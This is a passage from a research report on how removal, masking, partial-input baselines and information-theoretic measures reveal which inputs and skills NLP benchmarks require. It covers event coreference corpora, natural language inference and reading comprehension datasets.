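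A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, so a model's score has to be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model gets 40 right without the passage. Guessing on every question would yield about 25. If the model could solve 20 and guessed the other 80, it would get about 20 + 80/4 = 40. The rule would then count up to 40 questions as solvable without the passage, when only 20 are.

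The operation must also actually remove the information. If a reader can guess the missing words from the remaining ones, answering the question may still require the skill. Sugawara and colleagues checked 20 questions from each of two datasets, SQuAD v1.1 and RACE. After they removed function words such as "the" and "of", people could guess the relevant ones in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions. The answer did not depend on the guessed words in any of these cases. Forty questions is a small sample, but the check takes little work and most removal studies could include it. Prior knowledge causes a similar problem, because a model that already knows who wrote a novel can answer without the passage. Sugawara and colleagues suggest using fictional texts to avoid this.

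The hardest step is choosing an operation that stands for a skill. Sugawara and colleagues defined twelve pairs of a skill and an operation. For causal reasoning, they dropped causal words and clauses, such as those with "because", and for logical reasoning they dropped words such as "not" and "every". For arithmetic, they replaced numbers with random ones, and for following a text's argument, they shuffled its sentences. But a reader can often infer a cause without the word "because", so a model that still answers correctly may be reasoning about causes. The experiment shows only that the question can be answered without explicit causal words.

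An operation can also remove too much. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys its grammar, but it also separates names from their titles and numbers from their units, and any of these changes may explain a drop in scores. The rule also applies only to questions that the model already answers correctly. If the model solves half the questions in a dataset, the other half may require every skill in the definition, and the test would not show it.

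### When two cues carry the same information

In an invented corpus, C, a system decides whether two reports describe the same event. A model trained with both the date and the place gets 95% of the pairs right. Models trained with only the date or only the place also get 95%, and a model trained with neither gets 70%.

Removing either the date or the place alone does not lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 25 points. A researcher who tests one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes the same effect when a set of inputs is completely redundant, since the score might not fall until all of them are gone.

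Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, avoid this mistake. The researcher adds the pieces of information in every possible order, records how much each one changes accuracy when it is added, and averages those changes for each piece. If the date is added first, it raises accuracy from 70 to 95, and the place then adds 0. If the place is added first, it adds the 25 points and the date adds 0. The date therefore averages (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5 points, as does the place.

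These values add up to the correct total, but they don't show which pieces the corpus requires. Two more invented corpora have the same Shapley values for different reasons.

| Accuracy (%) of a model trained with | Corpus C | Corpus D | Corpus E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither date nor place | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Date only | 95 | 82.5 | 70 |
| Place only | 95 | 82.5 | 70 |
| Both | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Points lost by removing one | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
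| Shapley value of each | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Corpus C requires the date or the place, but not both. In corpus D, date and place contribute separately, and a system needs both for the top score. In corpus E, each is useless alone, as when two explosions share a date, two others share a city, and only the combination identifies an event. Reporting all four accuracies distinguishes these cases, which a single importance value per feature cannot do. The number of models to train doubles with each added piece of information, from 4 here to 16 for the four event components and 4,096 for twelve skills. Where that is too many, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features and retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know of for correlated features.

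Redundancy also makes importance values depend on which model is measured. Of two equally accurate models trained on corpus C, one may use only dates and the other only places. If shuffling the dates raises the date-based model's error from 5% to 30%, its reliance on dates is 6, while the place-based model's is 1. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) therefore measures importance across all the models that explain a dataset well, instead of just one.

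Fisher and colleagues had earlier proposed a range for the same purpose. They take every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them. For dates in corpus C, the range would run from 1 to at least 6. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature, which is close to a formal version of a required skill for that class. If the upper end is near 1, no good model in the class relies much on it. Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models and some related classes but left neural networks as an open problem, so most researchers who work with language models train several models and compare them.

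### The dispute over partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is an extreme case of retraining after removal. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes building one by choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch, and testing it. In language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). A hypothesis-only model never sees the premise, so in principle it has nothing to base the decision on.

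On SNLI, a corpus of 570,000 such pairs, Feng and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model that got 70.1% right, against 88.3% for a model with the full input. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to fit a given label, and many of the labels can be guessed from the wording alone. Researchers generally agree that a high score on partial input reveals a weakness in the corpus, but they disagree about what follows from a low score and about what a high score implies for models given the full input.

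Feng and colleagues show that a corpus can contain a shortcut even when partial-input models score low on it. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contains A, for instance, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. With a different premise code, the hypothesis codes stand for different labels. Neither code word alone reveals anything about the label, so partial-input models can't benefit from them, but a model that sees both can work out the label without understanding either sentence. The pattern is the same as in corpus E, except that a shortcut takes the place of real information.

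Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the unaltered corpus. When they gave the hypothesis-only model one more word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model now solved 15% of the examples it had failed before, which researchers often call the "hard" part of the corpus. In one example, the word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The training data contains several premises about children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying and labelled as contradictions. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would see no contradiction between the word "camera" and a crying boy. One could reply that people usually smile at cameras, so the word is weak but real evidence. The hypothesis-only test missed this pattern, whether or not it is an artifact.

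*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) questions whether strong partial-input baselines mean that models trained on the full input also ignore the premise, as many researchers had concluded. Srikanth and Rudinger selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl from a lush green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. They made 300 such edits to SNLI and 300 to a related corpus, in which a further sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get nearly all of the edited examples wrong.

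RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got about 73% of the edited SNLI examples right and about 75% of the others, which is good evidence that it used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but in their own breakdown it was 42% when an edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Each kind of edit has only 50 examples, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The model used the premise in many cases but not in others, and its accuracy was well below the 91% it reached on the ordinary SNLI test.

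A larger study by Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that the answer depends on the dataset. They replaced one part of each input with the same part of a random other example. A hypothesis about an executive's plan might then follow a premise about the settlement of the Ligurian coast, and the right label would almost always be neutral. They counted how often a model that had originally predicted a relation changed its prediction. The fine-tuned models changed their predictions in 47% to 82% of these cases on MNLI, a more varied counterpart of SNLI, and in at least 97% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset, they did so in more than 97% of cases, even though models given only the question score high on it.

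A model that merely checks whether the two sentences share words would do well on this test, since random sentences share few. The test also depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its premises are image captions, which mention men, women and dogs so often that only 70% of the sampled random pairs were neutral.

Their most useful result for judging a corpus is that two models got the same benchmark score despite differing greatly in their use of the premise. They retrained T5-large, another language model, on MNLI with mismatched pairs added to the training data and labelled neutral. The share of changed predictions rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%.

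The two sides of the dispute are therefore compatible. Srikanth and Rudinger are right that a partial-input baseline cannot show that a model trained on the full input ignores the premise. But even if that model uses the premise, the corpus still contains examples that a hypothesis-only model solves without luck, and a correct answer on those is no evidence that any model has compared the two sentences. SNLI as a whole still requires the premise under the working definition, because models that don't see the premise score far lower.

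### Measuring how much an input helps

Accuracy after removal is a coarse measure. A model may become much less certain of its answers before it gets any wrong, and two models may reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Measures from information theory can detect such differences.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measure how far an input or capability shortens the description of a dataset's labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the inputs and Alice must send Bob the labels. Both start with the same untrained model. For each label, Alice needs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label: 1 bit if p is 0.5, but only 0.15 bits if p is 0.9. After each label, both train their copies on everything sent so far. The total length is

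length = Σ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ), with the model trained on examples 1 to n − 1

To save computing time, they send the labels in nine blocks and retrain the model only between blocks. They then repeat the procedure with extra help added to the inputs, such as answers to simpler subquestions. The help is useful if it shortens the message.

The total covers the whole course of learning, which can explain conflicting results. Earlier studies disagreed about whether breaking questions down helps models on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions meant to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Perez and colleagues found that it does, but mostly when models have seen a small or moderate number of examples. The benefit shrinks by the end of training because models can learn what they need from the data directly, so studies that looked only at final scores would tend to miss it. But final scores are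 the right measure of what a corpus requires, because an aid that speeds up learning is not a required skill if models eventually do as well without it.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a given family of models, V, can extract from an input. Encrypting a text leaves its information intact in the classical sense but makes it useless to a model that can't decrypt it. They train one model on the inputs X and their labels Y, and another on the labels with an empty input. Usable information is the difference between the average uncertainty of the two:

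I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p for the correct label under the best model in the family that sees no input, and H(Y | X) is the same average under the best model that sees it. The difference can also be computed for a single example, which a total description length doesn't offer:

PVI = log₂ p(correct label with the input) − log₂ p(correct label without it)

With three equally common labels, the model without input gives each a probability of 1/3. If the model with input gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example has 1.43 bits of usable information. If it gives the correct label 0.1, the value is −1.74 bits, so the prediction would have been better without the input. Some of the examples with the lowest values in SNLI and in a grammar benchmark were mislabeled.

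Ethayarajh and colleagues study a particular cue by changing the input and computing the measure again. In a widely used hate-speech dataset, a list of 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. A system can therefore do well on that dataset with a word list, even if the dataset's definition of hate speech depends on context.

Both measures share the earlier limits. Their results depend on the models used, though Perez and colleagues reduce this dependence in some experiments by choosing among several kinds of model. Redundancy also remains a problem. In corpus C, the date adds no usable information once the place is known. Researchers still have to test combinations of inputs and argue that the information they removed corresponds to the skill they had in mind.

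### What each result allows one to conclude

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A feature has high importance in one model | This model uses the feature | Other models need it |
| The score falls after masking without retraining | This model does worse on masked text | The corpus requires the masked information |
| The score barely falls after removal | Most questions already solved are solvable without that information | The unsolved questions are too |
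| The score falls clearly even after retraining | Models of this kind need the information | No other model could do without it |
| The score holds without either of two cues but falls without both | Models of this kind need at least one of the two | Neither cue matters |
| A partial-input baseline scores well above chance | Part of the corpus is solvable without the rest of the input | Models with the full input ignore the rest |
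| A partial-input baseline scores near chance | This model found no usable pattern in that part | The corpus has no shortcuts |
| An input shortens the labels' description | The input helps these models learn | The corpus requires it |

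## Which parts of an event must a system understand to do well on the event corpora?

By definition, two event mentions corefer only if their actions, participants, times and places all match. A system may still do well on a corpus without comparing all four, and in 2021 Bugert and colleagues tested whether this is true of ECB+, GVC and FCC-T. They measured which information trained models used, then masked one of the four components at a time in the test data. They concluded that none of the three corpora requires all four. The evidence is strong for ECB+ and weaker for the other two.

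### A system with readable features

The leading event coreference systems of the time were mostly neural networks, and it is hard to tell from their output whether they compared dates or only verbs. Bugert and colleagues therefore built a simpler system from features that people can interpret, and accepted lower scores. They included most kinds of feature found in earlier systems so that the design would not exclude any component.

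The system compares two event mentions at a time. For the actions, it checks whether the words are identical or share a dictionary form, measures how similar their spelling is, and compares numerical representations of them from SpanBERT, a language model. For time, it computes the gap in years, months, weeks, days or hours between the dates it can find for the mentions. It has six ways of finding a date, including taking the publication date or the time expression nearest to the action. For location, it computes the distance between the two places and checks how soon they fall within the same larger region, using DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. For participants, it looks up named people and organisations in DBpedia and compares numerical representations of their entries. It also measures the similarity of the two articles and of the passages around the mentions.

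The choice of training pairs could have biased the results towards verbs. The largest group of mentions in the ECB+ training data has 38 members and would supply more coreferring pairs than the smaller half of all groups combined. Mentions in large groups mostly use the same few words, so verb matches would be far more common than anything else in a training set that included every pair. Bugert and colleagues limited the number of pairs from large groups. They also balanced the non-coreferring pairs between those from the same article, the same subtopic and different subtopics.

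For each corpus, they discarded the features that helped least on a separate development portion. They then trained an XGBoost classifier to estimate the probability that each pair of mentions corefers. XGBoost did better than three other kinds of classifier on all three corpora. A clustering step starts with every mention in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until none are close enough to merge. The higher the probability that mentions corefer, the closer they count as being. They trained five models per corpus with different random seeds and reported the average scores.

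### Which features the models used

The table lists the five features with the highest gain for each corpus. Gain measures how much the splits on a feature reduced the model's training error.

| Rank | ECB+ | FCC-T | GVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same dictionary form of action, 0.342 | Similar spelling of action, 0.302 | Similar spelling of action, 0.255 |
| 2 | Similar spelling of action, 0.248 | Same dictionary form of action, 0.145 | Weeks between publication dates, 0.126 |
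| 3 | SpanBERT similarity of action, 0.130 | Years between closest time expressions, 0.098 | Months between publication dates, 0.125 |
| 4 | Identical action words, 0.085 | Identical action words, 0.081 | Similarity of articles, 0.075 |
| 5 | Similarity of articles, 0.056 | Years between time expressions in the same sentences, 0.053 | Same dictionary form of action, 0.059 |
| Features kept | 9 | 16 | 34 |

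On ECB+, the top four features all compare action words and together account for about 80% of the total gain. None of the nine features kept for ECB+ compares times, places or participants directly. The features kept for FCC-T cover time and participants but not location. Of the 34 features in the GVC model, 14 compare times and only one compares places.

The order of features within a component means little, because words with the same dictionary form usually have similar spelling, and the model may rely on either one. The total for a component is more reliable, but the high rank of years on FCC-T may partly come from how Bugert and colleagues divided the corpus. The training articles cover tournaments in 2010, 2012 and 2014, so a gap in years can separate whole tournaments. The test articles all cover the 2018 World Cup, where that gap should help less.

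### What masking did to the scores

Bugert and colleagues then tested the trained models on data with one component masked. They replaced each word in that component with a random five-letter string, so two masked words would match only by chance. For FCC-T and GVC, they also removed publication dates. The table shows the change in LEA F1.

| Masked component | ECB+ (60.8 unmasked) | FCC-T (39.8 unmasked) | GVC (45.6 unmasked) |
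|---|---|---|---|
| Action | −14.29 | −18.48 | −23.26 |
| Participants | −1.76 | −17.31 | +0.61 |
| Location | −0.39 | −6.31 | −0.85 |
| Time, with publication date where available | +0.31 | −22.97 | −23.53 |
| Publication date only | not available | 0.00 | −8.27 |

On ECB+, only the action makes a large difference to the model's score. Even with the action words masked, the model scores 46.5, slightly more than the 43.1 from plain verb matching. It can still compare articles and passages, and ECB+ topics have largely distinct vocabularies, as *Okay, Let's Do This!* (2024) notes.

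On FCC-T, masking makes the model join groups it should keep apart. Without times, its precision falls from 30.4 to 9.3, while recall rises from 60.4 to 85.4. Bugert and colleagues point out that all the events in FCC-T are planned, so writers know the date, the place and often the teams in advance, and mention them frequently. Masking therefore removes more information from FCC-T than from the other corpora.

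On GVC, the model relies about equally on action and time. Bugert and colleagues were surprised that time expressions in the text seemed to matter more than publication dates. Looking at examples, they found that the entity recogniser often wrongly labelled ages as times, so masking times also removed information about victims. In "Two-year-old child shot in the chest in Palm Harbor", for example, it labelled "Two-year-old" as a time.

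Bugert and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that decisions on ECB+ depend mainly on actions. In their view, GVC requires a system to understand actions, times and, to some degree, participants, but does not test whether it understands places. They call FCC-T the most balanced of the three corpora.

### How well the numbers support the conclusion

The strongest evidence about ECB+ is that a simple baseline scores about as well as the full system. The baseline groups articles by vocabulary and then matches verbs. Its CoNLL F1 is 74.4, compared with 74.8 for the full system, and its LEA F1 is slightly higher, at 61.3 compared with 60.8. The full system's extra features for time, place and participants therefore added almost nothing to performance on ECB+.

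On the other two corpora, the full system clearly beats the same rule, by 54.3 to 42.9 CoNLL F1 on FCC-T and by 59.4 to 50.3 on GVC. Another baseline groups articles by date instead of vocabulary before matching verbs. It scores 51.5 on GVC, slightly better than grouping by vocabulary, but only 39.8 on FCC-T, worse than matching verbs with no grouping, probably because reports published weeks apart often mention the same football match.

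The published summary appears to contain a slip about FCC-T. It says the score falls by similar amounts without action, location or time, but in the masking results the three similar losses are for action, participants and time. The loss for location is only about a third of the loss for participants. An earlier passage of the same article names the right three components. The general conclusion still holds, because location is then the component that FCC-T does not clearly require.

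Masking locations lowered performance by 6.31 points on FCC-T, even though the model had no location features. A likely explanation is that national teams are named after countries. If the recognition program tags "France" or "Belgium" as a place, masking places also removes team names, and the participant and passage features lose information. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing locations from the effect of losing team names.

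The change of +0.61 for participants on GVC doesn't show that the corpus can be solved without knowing who was shot. GVC has no participant annotation, so Bugert and colleagues could mask only the entities that the program found in DBpedia. Most shooting victims are private people with no Wikipedia article, so many of their names probably stayed in the text, and the participant features would have had little to compare.

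The small effect of time on ECB+ also has more than one possible cause. The corpus has 6,833 marked actions but only 2,412 marked times and 2,205 marked locations, so most actions cannot have a time or place of their own to compare. Publication dates are also missing, and all those that Bugert and colleagues could recover by hand came from the newer half of the corpus. The mere presence of a date would therefore have revealed which half an article came from, and so which of a topic's two events it described. A model trained on ECB+ has little opportunity to learn to use time, whether or not dates could distinguish the corpus's events.

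The masking experiment also has a weakness common to removal tests done without retraining. The models were trained on complete text, and Bugert and colleagues set the cutoff for joining groups on complete text too. If a model were trained without dates, the cutoff set for it might be stricter and might prevent some of the mergers seen on FCC-T.

The baselines show that masking exaggerates the need for time. On GVC, verb matching with grouping by vocabulary reaches a LEA F1 of 34.7 without computing the gap between any two dates. The full system scores 45.6, so doing without such comparisons loses at most 10.9 points, compared with 23.5 under masking. On FCC-T, plain verb matching scores 26.2, so leaving out time loses at most 13.6 points, compared with 23.0 under masking. The same 13.6-point limit applies to participants, where masking led to a loss of 17.3.

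Bugert and colleagues also trained a neural system by Barhom and colleagues, which does not use publication dates. Its LEA F1 on GVC was 65.6, 20 points above the feature-based system, which has them. This further weakens the case for publication dates, but it doesn't settle whether GVC requires an understanding of time, because the neural system can still read time expressions in the text.

The claim that no corpus requires all four components is therefore well supported for ECB+, at least for systems like those in the study. For GVC and FCC-T, the claim depends mainly on the small role of location, which the study measured indirectly. The masking results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear about which of the other components these two corpora require.

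### Earlier tests on ECB+

Two earlier studies found that simple word comparisons account for most of the score on ECB+. In one of them, *“Bag of Events” Approach to Event Coreference Resolution*, Cybulska and Vossen (2015) represented each event as a template with five slots: action, time, location, human participants and non-human participants. News writers seldom repeat information, so a sentence often leaves some slots empty. To fill the gaps, Cybulska and Vossen first combined all the information in each article and used it to find articles with an event in common. They then compared individual mentions within those articles.

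The decision tree had a CoNLL F1 of 73 when it used only the overlap of words in each slot. When it also used overlap in word meanings, the position of the mentions and the corpus's own labels for which participants, times and places corefer, its F1 stayed at 73 and its score on BLANC, another coreference metric, rose only from 71 to 72. One reason even the correct labels helped so little could be that ECB+ does not connect participants, times and places to particular actions, so the system had to use everything in the sentence.

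The word overlap covered all five slots, so this result does not show that actions alone are enough. When Cybulska and Vossen reduced the template to two slots, CoNLL F1 fell from 73 to 70. A rule that matched only the action words scored 62, but it also lacked the step that finds related articles and could not learn from partial matches, so the 11-point difference does not measure what the other slots contribute. Cybulska and Vossen cite two earlier studies in which information about participants, times and places added about 2.4 and 4 points.

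Cremisini and Finlayson (2020), in *New Insights into Cross-Document Event Coreference*, tested four features with a very small neural network. They gave the system the correct grouping of articles and repeated the experiment on five divisions of the data.

| Features | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|
| All four | 74.8 |
| Similarity of action words only | 74.6 |
| Words of the event and its modifiers only | 55.7 |
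| Similarity of sentences only | 45.9 |
| Same part of speech only | 15.6 |
| All except similarity of action words | 63.4 |

The similarity of the action words alone, measured with numerical representations of their meaning, did almost as well as all four features together. The last row still includes action words, because they are among the words of the event and its modifiers. The loss of 11.4 points therefore understates how much the system depends on them. No feature isolates participants, times or places. The correct grouping of articles had also separated most of the competing events, such as the bank explosions in Oregon and Athens, so those components were rarely needed to tell events apart.

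These experiments do not show whether the other components are unnecessary for ECB+ or the systems extracted them too poorly to benefit. *Event Coreference Resolution via a Multi-loss Neural Network without Using Argument Information* (2020) describes a system that avoids separate information about participants, times and places because it is often missing from the text and programs make errors in extracting it. On that account, a system that understood the articles better might gain more from them. *Identity and Granularity of Events in Text* (2017) reports that the part of ECB+ used in coreference experiments covers only 1.8 sentences per article on average, so a system that looks only at those sentences will miss much of what a reader would know about each event.

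### Neural systems and matching action words

Later neural systems process the text around two mentions together and can in principle use everything in it. Several researchers have found that these systems still rely heavily on whether the triggers, the words that express the action, match. *A Rationale-centric Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) examines a leading system by Held and colleagues. In one example, the system wrongly classified two mentions as different events, and its score changed sharply when Ding and colleagues replaced one trigger with the other. The triggers were similar in form in 70% of the coreferring ECB+ pairs the system was trained on.

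Ding and colleagues call this a spurious pattern, but comparing actions is part of the task. The mistake is to treat a match as sufficient, and systems seldom lose points for that on ECB+.

To weaken the habit, they used GPT-3.5 to write new training examples. Some examples replaced a trigger with a synonym, and all changed other event details to reverse the correct answer. The share of coreferring pairs with similar triggers fell to 19.9%. The table shows CoNLL F1 on ECB+ for models trained on different versions of the data.

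| Training data | Coreferring pairs with similar triggers | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 83.2 |
| New details, same triggers | 91.4% | 82.9 |
| Synonyms, with looser changes to the text | 19.9% | 84.0 |
| Synonyms, with small changes to the relevant details | 19.9% | 85.0 |

The best version gained 1.8 points. Part of the gain came from the synonyms and part from the careful changes to the other details, which suggests both wording and context matter to some extent on ECB+. But a model trained mostly on pairs with matching triggers already scored 83.2, so relying on triggers lowered its score only slightly.

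Ding and colleagues applied models trained on ECB+ to football reports and examined 100 errors that the original model made and the improved one corrected. Of the 50 that were false links, half came from ignoring participants and similar details. For example, the original model treated "defeated Denmark" in one penalty shootout and "defeated Spain" in another as the same event. The sample contains only errors that the new training fixed, so it does not show how common such mistakes are among all the original model's errors.

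Ding and colleagues compare their final neural system, which scores 86.0 CoNLL F1 on ECB+, with a version of the verb-matching rule that scores 76.5. Under this report's working definition, this 9.5-point gap means ECB+ requires something the rule lacks. Bugert and colleagues could not see this gap because their own system scored no higher than the rule.

Some of the missing skill is surely recognising an action in different words, such as "checked into rehab" and "entered a rehab facility", which is still part of understanding actions. Context may also contribute. In *Enhancing Discourse Coherence to Improve Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, Chen, Xu and colleagues inserted two connecting sentences from related articles between the texts their system compared. On ECB+, F1 for single pairs of mentions rose from 68.7 to 77.6, and CoNLL F1 from 86.8 to 88.1. They attribute the gains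 to the added information about participants, but the inserted sentences can also supply dates, places or other wording for the action.

An experiment by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*, addresses participants, times and places more directly. Their system combines three scores: one from the full text, one from the text without the triggers, and one from the triggers alone, which it subtracts to correct for their influence. Without the score that ignores triggers, CoNLL F1 fell from 88.4 to 87.7 on ECB+ and from 79.0 to 78.3 on GVC. Without the correction, it fell by 0.5 and 0.4 points respectively. The main part of the system still read the full text in every case, so these small losses measure the value of the two additions and are weak evidence of how much information either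 corpus requires.

To find out whether ECB+ requires participants, times or places at this higher level, researchers would have to remove each from the training and test texts and retrain a strong neural system. The studies described here did not do this.

### What high scores on GVC leave out

Vossen and colleagues designed GVC so that systems would have to tell many similar shootings apart. But *2 * n is better than n^2* (2023) compares only mentions from the same subtopic, because the corpus has no links between subtopics. Each subtopic is a single shooting, so a system tested this way never has to decide whether two reports describe different shootings.

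Yao and colleagues also limit the task to pairs of mentions within a subtopic. They count 10,660 pairs from different articles in the GVC test data, which agrees with the roughly 10,000 such pairs that Bugert and colleagues found within subtopics. Another 435,000 pairs, about 98% of the total, are between subtopics, and times, places and victims' names would be most useful for those pairs. Yao and colleagues' best CoNLL F1 on GVC, 85.2, is therefore weak evidence that their system understands these parts of an event. It is also not directly comparable with the 59.4 of the feature-based system, which had to consider every pair.

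Within one shooting, a system mostly has to decide whether "shot", "killed" and "died" refer to the same event or to separate ones. In one error that Chen and colleagues report, their system linked "shooting" in one article to "shot" in another. They blame the similar triggers, the shared location "home" and the repeated name of a participant. But both articles concern a 16-year-old boy killed in Killingly, Connecticut, and the added sentences name the same 22-year-old as the gunman, so the mentions appear to come from one incident. Either the corpus treats the shooting as a whole and the shot that hit the boy as separate events, or the label is wrong. Closer attention to participants, time or place would not have corrected the answer in either case.

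The same problem affects tests of general language models. Yao and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 only the two sentences containing a pair of marked mentions and asked whether the mentions referred to the same event. Its CoNLL F1 was 79.2 on ECB+ and 55.8 on GVC. On GVC, it linked too many mentions, with a B³ precision of 35.4 and a recall of 82.6. If the pairs came from the same subtopic, as in the rest of the study, these errors would come from joining different events within one shooting, not from confusing two shootings.

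Results for other models of that period depended heavily on how they were tested. In the test by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 70 on ECB+ and Claude-2 scored 56.9, both below verb matching, but the models had to process all the articles on a topic at once, and Claude-2 left out 15% of the mentions. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues with a few worked examples, GPT-4 scored only 44. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't measure how well current models understand events.

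## Do reading, inference and image benchmarks require the inputs they supply?

The event coreference studies removed parts of an event from the text. In reading comprehension, language inference and questions about images, researchers can also remove a whole input that the task definition requires, such as the premise or the picture. Systems still answer many questions correctly on most of the benchmarks tested this way, though the share varies widely. A correct answer without the input can come from a shortcut, but also from luck, general knowledge or earlier exposure to the test, and recent studies have begun to distinguish these causes.

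### Reading comprehension with words missing or out of order

Sugawara and colleagues applied their twelve operations to ten reading datasets and trained BERT-large separately on each dataset. In five datasets, the answer is a stretch of the passage, scored by its word overlap with the correct answer (F1). The other five are multiple choice, scored by accuracy. The table shows the average share of its original score that the model kept across the ten datasets.

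| Change to the passage | Share kept | Share kept after retraining on changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Causal words dropped | 99.6% | not tested |
| Logical words dropped | 98.7% | not tested |
| Sentences reordered | 95.4% | not tested |
| Only content words kept | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 78.5% | 91.8% |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 61.6% | 80.1% |

The top rows are weaker evidence than they look. A SQuAD v1.1 passage has about 148 words and punctuation marks, and dropping causal words removes only 1.4 of them on average, so it could hardly have lowered the score much. The results for shuffled words are more informative because shuffling changes the whole passage.

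In the most drastic operation, Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech and a number, using the same number each time a word was repeated. A new model trained on the coded text scored 61.2 F1 on SQuAD v1.1, compared with 91.5 on normal text. One of the questions is to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858. In code, the question contains noun 7, noun 8 and verb 4, in that order. The passage has the same three codes shortly before nouns 27, 28 and 29, which stand for Saint Bernadette Soubirous. The model picked those three nouns, an answer it could find by matching codes without knowing what any word means.

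On HotpotQA this strategy worked only when the passage was short. The dataset mixes the paragraphs needed for each answer with irrelevant ones. Replacing words with codes cut F1 from 63.6 to 16.8 when the irrelevant paragraphs were included, but only from 76.3 to 56.4 when they were removed. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that distracting paragraphs push models to do more than match word patterns. Matching codes is indeed not enough when those paragraphs are present, but a model that knows ordinary vocabulary might find the right paragraph by its topic and still read it superficially.

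Replacing the words with codes lowered the model's accuracy to about the 25% expected from guessing on three of the multiple-choice datasets, probably because the options share too few words with the passage. Some of these datasets, including SWAG, had a different weakness. In SWAG, a system reads a sentence and picks the most likely continuation from four options. The model got 85.4% right with the full input and 74.9% right when it was trained and tested without the first sentence. Sugawara and colleagues suspect a leak, because the language model that generated the options was trained on the same collection of books as BERT, the model they tested.

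They also checked whether people could solve the altered questions. If people can, the question is simply easy, but if only the model can, it may be using a cue that people miss. They reused the questions from their check for guessable words, 20 from SQuAD v1.1 and 20 from RACE, a collection of exam questions. The model had answered all of them correctly in their original form.

| Change | SQuAD v1.1: people | SQuAD v1.1: model | RACE: people | RACE: model |
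|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only content words kept | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |
| Words replaced by codes | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |

Each question is worth five points, so most of the differences mean little. The clear exception is RACE with the whole passage shuffled, where the model solved 15 questions and people solved only 6. In one of these questions, the passage describes a teacher who calls up each pupil for a compliment, and the correct option is that he praises his students one by one. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the model exploits biases in the answer options and their relation to the passage. But the shuffled text still contains "admiration" and "individually", so the model may have matched these words to the option by meaning. That would be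 shallow reading, but it would not depend on an accident of the dataset.

### Language inference without the premise

In 2018, two groups independently trained hypothesis-only models, which are given the hypothesis without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier whose only features were words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

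The crowdworkers' writing habits made this possible. Each worker saw an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false. For the true sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a number to "some". For the neutral one, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". For the false one, they often used "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Length was also a clue, since 60% of the true sentences had seven words or fewer, while half of the sentences with at least twelve words were neutral.

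SNLI's instructions to annotators may have encouraged some of these habits. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset.

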